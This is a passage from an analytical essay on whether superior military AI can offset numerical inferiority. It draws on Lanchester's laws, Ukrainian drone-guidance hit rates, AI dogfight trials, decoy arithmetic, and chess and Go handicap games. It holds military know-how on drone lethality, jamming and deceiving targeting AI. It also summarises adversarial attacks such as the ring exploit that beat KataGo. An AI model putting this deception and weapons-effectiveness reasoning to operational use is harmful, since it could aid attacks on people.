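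New designs might escape the trade-off between numbers and effectiveness. Hughes calls a warship "unassailable" if its missiles outrange the enemy's, it can detect, track and target every approaching ship, and it can do its job without coming within their range. In Lanchester's terms, each enemy ship's effectiveness is then zero, so adding ships doesn't increase the enemy's strength. The warship also needs a missile for every ship the enemy can send, so the new weapon has to be plentiful or reusable as well as superior.

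Timing matters because AI and hardware both keep changing. Suppose the leader's weapons are nine times as effective and the rival has twice as many. Under the square law, the leader is well ahead, nine to four. If the rival's numerical advantage grows to four to one over two years, the leader's weapons must be 16 times as effective just to break even. The leader would have to increase its advantage in effectiveness by a third each year while the rival tried to copy its AI.

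Fighting can widen the hardware gap further. Peter Layton, of the Griffith Asia Institute in Australia, cites RAND research to describe a war in which American industry replaces losses too slowly and the American lead in technology shrinks as the war goes on. If AI helped the leader expand its factories quickly, the hardware gap would close instead.

### The same war with different inputs

A simple calculation combines the four questions. Suppose the leader in AI has 1,000 weapons, its rival starts with 5,000, and the battle follows the square law. The inputs below are invented.

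| | Inputs closer to the saturation case | Inputs closer to the compounding case |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness of the leader's weapons relative to the rival's | 4 | 10 |
| Groups in which the rival has to fight | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the rival's weapons that a new weapon disables | none | 20 per cent |
| Growth in the rival's arsenal before the war | 20 per cent | none |
| Rival's usable weapons | 6,000 | 4,000 |
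| Leader's strength | 4 million | 10 million |
| Rival's strength | 36 million | 8 million |
| Winner | rival, with about 5,660 weapons left | leader, with about 450 weapons left |

In the right-hand column, the leader needs all of its advantages to win. The rival would win if the leader's weapons were only four times as effective, if the rival fought as one group, if the new weapon failed, or if the rival had time to expand its arsenal by a fifth. Two analysts could therefore agree on three of the four questions and still expect different winners.

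A single very large advantage can also be enough. Starting from the left-hand column, the leader would win if its weapons were more than 36 times as effective, if it could split the rival's force into ten groups, if a new weapon disabled more than two thirds of the rival's arsenal, or if the leader more than tripled its own arsenal before the war. Under the linear law, splitting the rival's force would not help, but weapons a little more than six times as effective would be enough.

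## How much better targeting and autonomy can add

Better AI adds most to a weapon that usually fails. If AI raises a drone's hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent, the same number of drones will score five times as many hits. Perfect guidance would then add only a third more hits.

The same arithmetic applies to the *kill chain*, the steps from detecting a target to destroying it. If the steps fail independently of one another, their success rates multiply to give that of the whole chain, $P$:

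$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

A chain might have five steps: finding the target, identifying it, sending a weapon in time, getting past the defences and hitting.

| Success rate of each step | Success rate of the whole chain | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.8% | |
| 90% | 59% | 7.6 times |
| 99% | 95% | 1.6 times |
| 100% | 100% | 1.05 times |

Accuracy can therefore make up for only a limited disadvantage in numbers. If the enemy's AI gets each step right 60 per cent of the time, a perfect chain is only about 13 times as effective per shot. That would be enough for a side outnumbered ten to one under the linear law, but the square law requires a hundredfold advantage. If the enemy gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, a perfect chain is only 1.7 times as effective, which is far too little under either law.

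The value of better AI depends on which steps in the chain still fail often, because one weak step can limit the success of the whole chain. Suppose a force finds only a tenth of its targets but completes each of the other four steps 99 per cent of the time. Perfecting those four steps would raise its overall success rate by about 4 per cent, while finding every target would raise it tenfold.

### Missile defence as an exception

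A defence that improves from 90 to 99 per cent interception stops only a tenth more missiles, but it cuts the number that get through by a factor of ten, as in the example of drones attacking an invasion fleet. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent cuts that number tenfold again. Each improvement forces the attacker to fire ten times as many missiles to do the same damage. In principle such improvements can continue indefinitely, so returns to better defence need not level off, even when the defence already works well.

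Some weaknesses may affect every layer of a defence. Two layers that each stop 90 per cent of missiles will together stop 99 per cent if they fail independently. But if 2 per cent of the missiles have a shape or flight path that neither layer can detect, at least 2 per cent will get through.

The savings in interceptors are also limited. A defender that fires all its shots together needs four interceptors per missile to stop 99 per cent of missiles if each interceptor hits 70 per cent of the time, and two if each hits 90 per cent of the time. Even with perfect interceptors, the defender would still use one per missile and could run out, as in the salvo model.

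An attacker facing a near-perfect defence can also gain a great deal from better AI. If the defence stops 99 per cent of missiles, AI that finds a route or disguise that lets 10 per cent through makes the attacker's arsenal ten times as effective.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a talk from September 2024, Scharre notes that human pilots steer most drones in Ukraine remotely, so the drones depend completely on their communications link. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control of the drone just before it reaches the target. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes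 interfere with Ukrainian drones. A signal delay of two or three seconds makes moving vehicles even harder to hit.

The pilot hands control to guidance software by selecting a target on the screen and flipping a switch. One algorithm then follows the target in the camera image while another flies the drone. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a module for this that contains a camera and a small computer and costs about $50 to $100.

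The table below compares hit rates with and without such software. Joshi gave ChinaTalk the figure for elite pilots, and the other observed rates come from Bondar's interviews.

| Who or what steers the final approach | Hit rate | Drones needed for 100 hits |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot | 10–20% | 500–1,000 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 200–333 |
| Elite pilot | up to 75% | 133 or more |
| AI guidance | 70–80% | 125–143 |
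| Perfect guidance | 100% | 100 |

The software is worth hundreds of extra drones to a typical pilot but barely changes the hit rate of the best pilots. Its main benefit to an elite unit may be that it requires only short training, so losing a skilled pilot is less serious.

Bondar reports that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the success rates with and without guidance. But some of those companies sell the software, and interviews cannot control for the weather, the target or the strength of the jamming. She concludes that guidance makes success three to four times as likely, which fits the upper end of her range for unguided success. If the unguided rate were 10 per cent, the gain would be at least sevenfold. The interviews also don't separate losses caused by jamming from those caused by pilots' mistakes, so they cannot show how much of the gain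 would disappear where there is little jamming.

A hit does not always destroy the target. According to the study for CSIS, the software brings a drone within a "reasonable radius" of the target but cannot reliably strike a tank's weakest point. Suppose 75 per cent of drones hit and a third of those hits destroy the tank. If every drone hit, the share that destroy a tank would rise from 25 to 33 per cent. If better AI instead made every current hit fatal, the share would rise to 75 per cent. Better AI may therefore have more room to increase the share of drones that destroy a tank than the share that hit one.

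In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reports Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, and calls this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". The twelve-fold figure is too high unless the number of drones also rises several times. If guided drones hit four times as often as unguided ones and make up half of an otherwise unchanged fleet, the fleet gets two and a half times as many hits. Putting existing software on the other half would increase hits by another 60 per cent. Until nearly every drone has guidance, a military may gain more by putting adequate AI on more drones than by improving the AI.

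All these hit rates compare AI guidance with none, so they support the claim that adequate AI makes cheap weapons much better, but not the claim that still better AI would add little. Bondar gives one figure that compares older software with newer. Drones used to recognise targets from 300 metres away, but now do so from an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions. If a jammer reaches 300 metres, increasing the recognition range to one kilometre lets the drone lock on safely outside the jammer's range. Going from one kilometre to two adds much less against the same jammer, though it would help if the enemy built stronger ones.

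### AI pilots against human pilots

AI has more to learn in air combat than in guiding a drone over the last kilometre of its flight. In 2023, AI flew a modified F-16, the X-62A VISTA, against an F-16 with a human pilot for the first time, according to *ACE*, a page from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The flights took place at Edwards Air Force Base in California, which reports that the team went from installing AI in the test aircraft to flying the first dogfight in less than a year.

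Copp (2024) reported that Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, rode in the front seat of the AI-flown aircraft during a mock dogfight with a human pilot in May 2024. The aircraft fired no real weapons, and each side tried to get into position for a simulated cannon or short-range missile shot. DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* quotes him as calling the result "roughly an even fight". He said the human pilot was very good and had two or three thousand hours of experience, according to Sandboxx's *The Air Force's dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill*.

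This is weak evidence of how good the AI was. The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, but officials would not tell Defense News (2024) how many times the AI had won. They said the purpose was to show they could test such AI safely. Kendall's judgement is informed, but he led the service that was promoting the technology. The tests also covered only close-range fights, and at longer range detecting the enemy first may matter more than flying well.

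If the AI is about as good as an experienced pilot, that already favours mass. A person needs years to fly 2,000 hours, but an air force can copy software into every aircraft it builds. The trials provide less evidence about what AI beyond that level would add, because they compared AI with people. Officials said they had tried AI agents with different capabilities, but they gave no scores that would let outsiders compare them.

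In a duel, the gain could in principle be very large. If every fight between two otherwise equal aircraft ends with one shot down, a pilot who wins half the fights has an exchange ratio of one, a pilot who wins 90 per cent has a ratio of nine, and a pilot who wins 99 per cent has a ratio of 99. As with missile defence, reducing an already low failure rate continues to improve the result.

The aircraft partly determines whether better AI could win that often. Kendall explained that each pilot in such a fight tries to fly as close to the optimal path as possible. The engine and wings limit how tightly the plane can turn and how quickly it can regain speed. Superhuman AI would win only slightly more often than experienced pilots do if they already fly close to those limits, but it could win nearly every time if they often choose the wrong manoeuvre. Matches between successive versions of the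 AI in identical aircraft could help settle which is true.

### Finding what the enemy hides

A guided drone or an AI-flown fighter still needs a target, and attempts to find one may fail much more often than attempts to hit it. In *Military Deception* (2019), Geist and Blumenthal argued that AI might help the side that hides more than the side that searches. Both worked at RAND, where Burdette and his co-authors later made a similar case.

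The hider starts with better information than the finder. It knows where all its forces are and can record exactly how they look to cameras and radar, while the finder has incomplete data, some of it false. Geist and Blumenthal point out that the hider can use its own records to train deception software. In one technique, one program creates fake images or signals while another tries to detect them, and both improve as they compete. This technique produces realistic pictures of imaginary people, and it could also imitate the radar signal of a missile launcher.

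The hider could also try to confuse the enemy instead of making a convincing fake. The same technique can create pictures that look like a real scene at first glance but contain nothing that a person or a machine can recognise. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that an army might do something similar on a battlefield by arranging decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment. Software that detects fakes would be little help, because it has to learn from real examples and the hider can mix fakes into them.

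The finder's other difficulty is combining data from many sensors. Suppose a satellite, a drone and a ground radar each detect ten vehicles. To track the vehicles, the software has to work out which detection from each sensor belongs to which vehicle. With two sensors, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the detections, and efficient methods can find the best one. Adding the third sensor raises the number to about 13 trillion. ScienceBlog reports that RAND describes this kind of problem as NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

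NP-hardness describes the worst cases. Planning the shortest delivery route is also NP-hard, yet companies plan good routes every day. If the ten vehicles are far apart, a computer can use their positions to immediately rule out most of the 13 trillion matches. A commander can also use an imperfect answer. An AI that correctly tracks nine of the ten vehicles may find enough targets without fully solving the mathematical problem.

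An enemy that understands the software can still create hard cases, for example by driving vehicles close together and surrounding them with decoys, which makes the worst case more likely than it would be by chance. But to do this reliably, the enemy needs to know a lot about the sensors, and it has to position its forces to deceive, which may make them worse at fighting. Geist and Blumenthal also acknowledge that commanders often refuse to spend resources on deception, because a trick that the other side sees through is worse than useless.

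NP-hardness also leaves open how close today's AI is to the best possible performance. Geist and Blumenthal wrote that existing systems for combining sensor data worked fairly well with little noise but quickly got worse in harder conditions. Some experts they cite thought the usual methods were unsound and could give the wrong answer from good data. Geist and Blumenthal offered this as a reason to doubt how well finders can do. But if finding often fails because of poor methods, better AI could improve it a lot.

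A stronger part of RAND's argument is that no AI can analyse data it lacks. If a decoy and a launcher look identical to every sensor the finder has, even superhuman AI can only guess. But making a decoy identical to every sensor may not be cheap. An inflatable launcher might fool a camera, but it gives off no engine heat, leaves no deep tracks and receives no fuel deliveries. Better AI could detect such differences in data the finder already has, and might work out which new sensor would reveal the most.

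### How decoys change the value of better AI

Suppose a defender has ten launchers and 90 decoys. The attacker always recognises a real launcher but sometimes mistakes a decoy for one. If it cannot tell them apart at all, it has to strike all 100 objects. The table shows how many it has to strike as its AI gets better at ruling out decoys, and how that number changes if the defender adds more decoys.

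| Share of decoys the AI recognises | Objects to strike with 90 decoys | Objects to strike with 900 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 910 |
| 90% | 19 | 100 |
| 99% | about 11 | 19 |
| 99.9% | about 10 | about 11 |

With 90 decoys, better AI adds little once it recognises 99 per cent of them. With 900, going from 99 to 99.9 per cent still cuts the number of weapons the attacker needs by more than 40 per cent. Adding decoys therefore raises the accuracy at which returns level off, which gives the attacker more reason to improve its AI. The extra decoys also help the defender, because an attacker whose AI recognises 90 per cent of decoys needs about five times as many weapons against 900 as against 90.

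The table assumes that adding decoys doesn't make the attacker's AI worse at recognising each one. Better AI on the hiding side could make decoys harder to recognise, by designing more convincing ones or moving them more realistically. If it cut the share of decoys that the attacker recognises from 99 to 90 per cent, an attacker facing 900 decoys would again have to strike 100 objects instead of 19.

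Better AI can therefore help a force hide as well as find its enemy. Carrizales, Zhang and Bihl tested this in a simple simulated game of hide and seek, with AI agents that learned by trial and error using one of two standard algorithms, PPO or SAC. Each side had its greatest advantage when it used SAC against an opponent using PPO. Such a simulation cannot show how armies would fare, but unlike the field evidence from Ukraine, it compares one AI with another. The result gives no reason to assume that hiding will protect a rival with adequate AI from an enemy with better AI.

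Simple tricks may help a rival that lacks frontier AI but can afford plenty of ordinary concealment. A RAND report finds that "adversarial attacks", carefully designed patterns that make AI overlook an object, are hard to use outside the laboratory because they require a lot of knowledge about the target system. It adds that cheaper, more practical methods often work better. The report also finds that combining different kinds of sensors makes adversarial attacks less likely to succeed, which helps the side searching for targets.

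Seeing all of an enemy's forces would still not reveal its plans. The Modern War Institute at West Point gives the example of Cannae, where the Romans could see nearly all of Hannibal's army. They attacked its centre, as he had expected, and he surrounded and destroyed them. To help the Romans, an AI that located every soldier would also have had to infer that Hannibal wanted them to attack the centre.

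### Why adequate AI may not stay adequate

The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* summarises AI's near-term military uses as "find and fool". It describes AI as better and much faster than people at finding things in a cluttered scene, but easy to deceive. An AI that performs well today gives the enemy a strong incentive to learn to deceive it.

Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that Chinese troops are already learning to alter how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that enemy AI misidentifies them. Defense One (2025) also describes Chinese plans to trap an enemy's algorithms in fruitless searches, attack its data centres and flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise. These accounts don't show how well such methods would work against a capable opponent.

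The war in Ukraine has made some equipment inadequate. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, and the drone communicated on fixed radio frequencies. That was adequate where there was little jamming, but Russian jammers cut the drone's range and broke its connections. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement, the X10D, which can resist jamming and navigate without satellite signals. Part of the improvement came from better software and more data, which raised the maximum height for navigating by camera from 30 metres to 300.

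Target recognition needs similar upkeep. Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models on new battlefield data because both sides keep changing their decoys and camouflage, according to the study for CSIS. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* calls the wider pattern an "adaptation spiral". At an April 2026 event recorded in CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* (2026), Bondar said Ukraine was adapting its technology almost in real time.

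Each new countermeasure can restore the value of better AI. If new decoys cut a drone's hit rate from 75 to 25 per cent, software that recognises the decoys and brings the rate back to 75 per cent triples the number of hits. So even if returns level off against each countermeasure, they may not level off over the course of a war.

How fast a side adapts may then matter more than its AI's peak performance. Suppose the enemy introduces a new countermeasure every 12 weeks, and each one cuts the hit rate from 75 to 25 per cent until engineers retrain the model. A side that retrains in two weeks averages about 67 per cent, while one that takes eight weeks averages about 42 per cent and has to launch 60 per cent more drones for the same number of hits.

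Fast adaptation does not necessarily require frontier AI. Ukrainian companies can quickly retrain small models on small sets of images, and they depend on soldiers to send back pictures of the latest decoys. A rival whose engineers work closely with frontline soldiers might adapt faster than a country with more capable models but slow procurement. Better AI would help the country with more capable models more if it could predict countermeasures and train against them before the enemy used them.

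Better AI could also help the leader invent countermeasures faster than its rival can respond. If the rival needs eight weeks to retrain its AI and faces a new countermeasure every four, its hit rate will stay low. The leader would still have to build decoys or jammers and get them to its troops, which may take longer than designing them. Countermeasures that need only paint, a software update or a new pattern of movement would spread much faster.

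Adapting can also make cheap weapons more expensive. A small model on a cheap chip cannot recover details that a poor camera never recorded. If a $500 drone needs a $100 guidance module, $600,000 buys 1,000 drones. If new decoys force each drone to carry $1,000 of sensors and computing power instead, the same money buys 400. The rival could keep its AI adequate, but it would have 60% fewer drones.

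## How far better planning makes up for fewer weapons

In a real war, it is hard to separate the effect of a better plan from that of better weapons, better crews or luck. Board games allow a cleaner measurement because the stronger player can start with pieces missing. The largest handicap the stronger player can overcome shows how much missing material better thinking can make up for.

### Chess engines that start a piece down

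Chess players call such a handicap "odds". Several developers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, to play without a knight, a rook or its queen, and anyone can challenge it on the website Lichess. They measure its results in Elo ratings. A player with rating $R_A$ who meets a player with rating $R_B$ should score on average, counting a draw as half a point:

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

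A 200-point lead therefore means an expected score of 76 per cent, and a 400-point lead means 91 per cent. An international master typically has a rating of about 2400, a strong grandmaster about 2600 and the best human about 2850.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event in which club players and masters had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and usually played without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a separate challenge in which Leela gave up its queen for one of its opponent's knights.

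| Leela's handicap | Human's time for the game | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 75% |
| Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | players rated 2166 on average | 71% |
| Queen for knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | Felix Xie, an international master | 56% |
| Queen for knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players | 41% |

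The time an opponent has to think makes a large difference. Playing without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated about 2900 in blitz games but only about 2300 in the long games in Jerusalem. That 600-point difference is about the same as that between a strong grandmaster and a decent club player. A military with faster AI might gain a similar advantage if it could force its enemy to decide quickly.

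The extra rook helped only players who made almost no mistakes. Lichess measures the accuracy of a player's moves by comparing them with those of Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine. Nobody in Jerusalem won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Similarly, in the simulations of 73 Easting, correcting only one of the two Iraqi errors hardly raised American losses.

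Avoiding defeat was easier than winning. Players in the queen-for-knight challenge could often draw, because Leela would usually allow the same position to repeat if it was still far behind. Eight of the 31 rook-odds games in Jerusalem also ended in draws. The draws partly reflect how the developers set up the engine, but they fit the idea that a larger, less skilful force may be able to stop a more skilful one from winning even when it cannot win itself.

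Ordinary online games look even more one-sided. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler counted a month of games in which Leela played without a knight, and found that it scored 92 per cent against players rated 2389 on average. But *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that online statistics overstate the engine's strength, since people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder challenge, and many copy Leela's fast pace. The Jerusalem tournament paid players for wins and draws, so its results are more reliable.

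Handicap games show that returns to better chess software continued against human opponents long after engines could beat every human at equal material. Games at equal material can hide this improvement because engines already win them. According to Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games*, the engine Komodo Dragon had three wins and eight draws in 21 games against grandmasters when it played without a knight. By late 2025, Leela's developers thought that their engine would be an even match for a strong grandmaster at the same handicap, even in long games. *Search-contempt* (2025) credits one improvement in how Leela searches for moves with a gain of 150 points against humans online.

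### Why a strong opponent raises the price

An extra chess piece is worth more to a stronger player. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* quotes an estimate by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the Leela bots, that an extra knight makes up for a gap of about 1,000 rating points if the weaker player is near international master level. At a rating of 1800, it makes up for perhaps 600 points. Between eight-year-olds, who constantly lose pieces by accident, it may make up for only 50.

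Leela also relies on typical human weaknesses. An article on Lichess explains that Leela avoids exchanging pieces even when this makes its position objectively worse, because it aims to exploit human play instead of finding the best move against a perfect defence. The article compares this to always playing paper against someone who seems to play only rock, which works well until the opponent notices and switches to scissors.

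More computing power does not necessarily make a chess engine better at odds games, in which it starts with fewer pieces. *Search-contempt* reports that earlier versions of Leela got better at these games as they examined more positions, but only up to a point, after which they began to play like normal engines and became weaker. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* reports that its author, an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100, lost only one of ten games against Stockfish, a normal engine, when it started without its queen. A commenter puts the strength of the Leela version that plays with the same handicap at 2630 in blitz. The two engines differ mostly in how well they exploit a person's mistakes, so a military planner might also need a good model of its particular enemy, in addition to raw intelligence.

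Games between engines are a closer analogue to a war against a rival with adequate AI. A commenter in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* expects that Leela's tricks, which work very well on people, will probably work less well on other engines. After one series of handicap games, described in Schröder and Kaufman's *Stockfish handicap match*, Ed Schröder concluded that Stockfish had to start about a full piece down before its opponents could trouble it. In blitz against grandmasters, Leela can often give up much more than that and still win.

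With an extra knight, far weaker chess engines could match Stockfish. Kaufman (2020), in *Stockfish Handicap Matches*, estimated that Stockfish 11 without a knight scored 50 per cent in very fast games against engines rated about 2750. Hintze, in *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, rates Stockfish 11 at 3400. If the two rating scales are comparable, those engines would score about 2 per cent against it with equal material. By the usual piece values, the extra knight gave them only 8 per cent more material.

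An extra knight is not always enough for a weaker engine to match a stronger one. *Stockfish Handicap Matches* also reports that Komodo 14 scored 79 per cent against two weaker engines after starting without a knight. A rival's AI can be well below the frontier and still fight evenly with a small material advantage, but it has to reach a certain level to do so.

Hintze's experiment partly contradicts Kaufman's rule. He made Stockfish play itself at 20 levels of search depth with various pieces missing, and found that a missing piece lowered the ratings of the weaker levels more than those of the stronger ones. He suggests this is partly because strong engines are better at saving a draw. His ratings depend on several fitted curves, and nobody has peer-reviewed the paper. His weakest level was already rated about 1600, so the experiment provides little evidence about beginners. Still, the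 result is a reason not to assume that extra material always becomes more valuable as both sides improve.

### How the larger side can simplify the fight

Shin Jin-seo, the world's number one Go player, played three games in July 2026 against KataGo, the strongest Go program. He started with two extra stones, worth about 18 points, or 5 per cent of the board's 361 points, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he won 2–1, although some analysts had thought a human might need six stones.

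The time limits also favoured Shin. Yangcheng Evening News' *韓国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. He still lost the first game after his estimated chance of winning had passed 99 per cent, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently at this handicap.

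Shin changed his approach for the second game, steering the opening into a long, well-known sequence that settled a quarter of the board within 53 moves, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. KataGo then had less room to create complications, and Shin kept enough of his early lead to win.

Chess players who are ahead in material do the same by exchanging pieces. If one side starts without its queen, its opponent has 39 points of material against 30, or 30 per cent more. Once the two sides exchange all their bishops and knights, the opponent has 27 points against 18, or 50 per cent more. Each even exchange increases the larger force's relative advantage and leaves fewer opportunities for clever play.

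A rival with more weapons would therefore prefer a simple war of attrition, such as one fought by firing missiles at fixed targets like ports and airfields. The side with better AI would prefer a war with many possible moves, in which it can avoid trading losses equally. Geography may limit that choice, because a fleet that has to land an army on one of a few beaches has far fewer ways to surprise its enemy than an army on an open plain.

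The commentator Park Jung-sang, a top-ranked professional, told The Korea Times that a human who had not spent the past decade learning from AI would have struggled even with three handicap stones. Training with AI has thus narrowed the gap between professionals and the AI they play against. Officers could likewise train with their own country's AI, even if it were worse than the enemy's.

### Hidden information and surprising weaknesses

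The video game StarCraft II is closer to war than chess or Go in two respects. Players build factories and armies, and they see only the parts of the map near their own units. In January 2019, the AI company DeepMind showed recordings of its program AlphaStar beating two professional players ten games to none. A later version that year ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players.

AlphaStar's early wins did not come from planning alone. It could give many precise commands in a few seconds of battle, and critics argued that it had won partly through speed. DeepMind tightened the limits on its actions in the later version. In a live rematch, one of the professionals beat a version with a more restricted view of the map. He kept landing a few units near its base, and AlphaStar kept marching its army back to deal with them. Neither side in these games started with extra factories or troops,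 so the results do not show how much extra production would have offset AlphaStar's skill.

A program that is superhuman on average can also have a serious weakness. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games against a superhuman version, even though human amateurs could beat their program. It won by letting KataGo form a ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until it was too late. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

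A rival with worse AI might therefore find a trick that defeats a much better military planner. But Wang and his colleagues could practise against KataGo as often as they liked. To do the same, a rival would probably need a stolen copy of the enemy's AI or a very good imitation. The trick would also have to keep working after its first use. KataGo's developers trained it against the known attack, but researchers then found new ones.

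### Trials of AI military planners

Armed forces were using AI for planning long before these games. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes DART, a program the US military used in the 1990s to plan the transport of troops and supplies. Such planning can partly replace mass, because a force that reaches the battle sooner needs fewer reserves elsewhere.

In 2025, the US Air Force compared software with human staff in a series of experiments called DASH. Major General Robert Claude said in September that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. The software therefore produced roughly 400 times as many options per minute, though Claude added that not all of them were viable. After a later DASH experiment, the air force reported that 97 per cent of the best software's options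 were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of those from human staff, who took about 19 minutes.

These figures come from the air force, which is developing the technology, and they measure the quality of options before anyone has tried them. Viable plans can also differ in quality. The air force did not report how many more battles the software's plans would win, or how many fewer weapons they would need. It also compared software with people, so the results are better evidence of the value of adequate AI than of what a still better planner would add.

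Faster planning may save little time overall. If aircraft need six hours to arm, fly to their targets and return, cutting 16 minutes of planning to eight seconds shortens the cycle by only about 4 per cent. Faster planning matters much more in missile defence, where a commander may have only a few minutes to respond.

A rival can also develop such tools. Mishra and colleagues report that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations automatically. If both sides test thousands of plans in simulation, the side with better AI keeps an advantage only where its plans or simulations are better.

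### What a planner cannot know

According to ScienceBlog's summary, RAND thinks commanders lack information more than they lack thinking capacity. For example, a brigade whose communications are jammed may know that a bridge has collapsed while headquarters still plans to send tanks across it. A more intelligent planner at headquarters would make the same mistake unless it could infer the collapse from other evidence, such as a column of vehicles that had stopped moving.

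An opponent can also make itself impossible to outguess by choosing at random. Someone who plays rock, paper, scissors at random will lose only a third of the time, however clever the other player is. Similarly, if an attacker chooses at random among three equally good routes and the defender can guard only one, even the best planner will guard the right one only a third of the time. Any computer can choose at random, so this tactic does not require frontier AI. But the routes are rarely equally good, and a better planner might find a way to make two of them unusable before the attack.

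The political scientist Jon Lindsay makes a broader objection in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. He argues that commercial AI succeeds because it has plenty of data, many chances to learn and stable institutions around it. An online shop, for example, can test a prediction on millions of customers a day. Wars are rare and unpredictable, so a general may get only one chance to find out whether a planned invasion works. Wars also produce incomplete information, and no common authority enforces rules in them.

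Lindsay also criticises assuming that AI will replace people while everything else stays the same. Cars replaced horses only after societies had built roads, petrol stations and repair shops. Similarly, he expects armies that adopt AI to need more standardised procedures, which could leave them with more administrative complexity than they can manage. He thinks an AI drone swarm might well defeat a company of today's soldiers, but doubts that the company would still fight the same way once such swarms existed.

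Lindsay's argument is strongest for AI that learns mainly from past examples. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and a military planner could practise in simulated wars if the simulations were accurate enough. Cyber conflict may meet his conditions best. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that AI can practise directly on digital systems and generate useful data through experiments or self-play, but finds the field too varied to say whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall.

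### Where a superhuman planner could still gain

A superhuman planner could still gain a lot. Speed can turn a small advantage in judgement into a large one if the enemy has to respond before its commanders understand what is happening, as Leela's results in blitz chess suggest. The planner could also create the confusion that RAND expects will hamper other planners, and use it to hide its own side's forces.

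War also gives a planner more freedom than a board game does. As *When do brains beat brawn in chess* acknowledges, the real world allows for secrets, new technology, betrayal and far more possible strategies, which all favour the more intelligent side. A military planner can also choose what to attack, whereas a chess engine must attack the king. Lohn lists the freedom to choose targets, timing and goals among the arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker, and the same freedom exists in other kinds of war.

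Choosing the right targets could make up for a huge disadvantage in numbers. Suppose a rival has 5,000 drones but only 50 vehicles that can launch them. Destroying the vehicles would take a hundredth as many successful strikes as destroying the drones one by one. The rival could notice this weakness even with less capable AI, and could build more launchers or hide the ones it has. But finding the weakness might take a good planner an afternoon, while building another 200 launch vehicles could take a year. Even a short lead in planning could then be decisive, as long as the side with better AI knew where the launchers were and had enough weapons to hit them all before the rival dispersed them.

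## Whether better AI produces weapons that numbers cannot answer

The best planner still has to fight with the weapons its side already has, but a new design could make the enemy's weapons useless, as in Hughes's example of the unassailable warship. The compounding case is strongest here because its advocates expect superhuman AI to produce such weapons repeatedly. How much this helps depends on how quickly designs become weapons troops can use.

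### From design to working weapon

A new weapon goes through design, testing, production and fielding, when troops receive it and learn to use it. Suppose a programme takes ten years, three of them spent on design. The table shows how many years each stage takes as AI speeds up more of the stages.

| What AI speeds up | Design | Testing | Production | Fielding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
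| Design becomes instantaneous | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Testing also takes half as long | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Production also takes half as long | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Testing and production take a tenth as long | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.6 |

If AI made design instantaneous but sped up nothing else, the weapon would still take seven years to arrive. It would then have to beat the arsenal the rival has at that point, not today's. If AI also made testing and production ten times as fast, the weapon would arrive in less than two years, most of which would be spent training the troops.

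The 30 per cent share is only an illustration, but ten years is realistic. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that 43 major American programmes took 11 years on average to reach initial capability, the point at which some units can use the weapon. Another 17 that have not yet reached it are expected to take more than 12 years.

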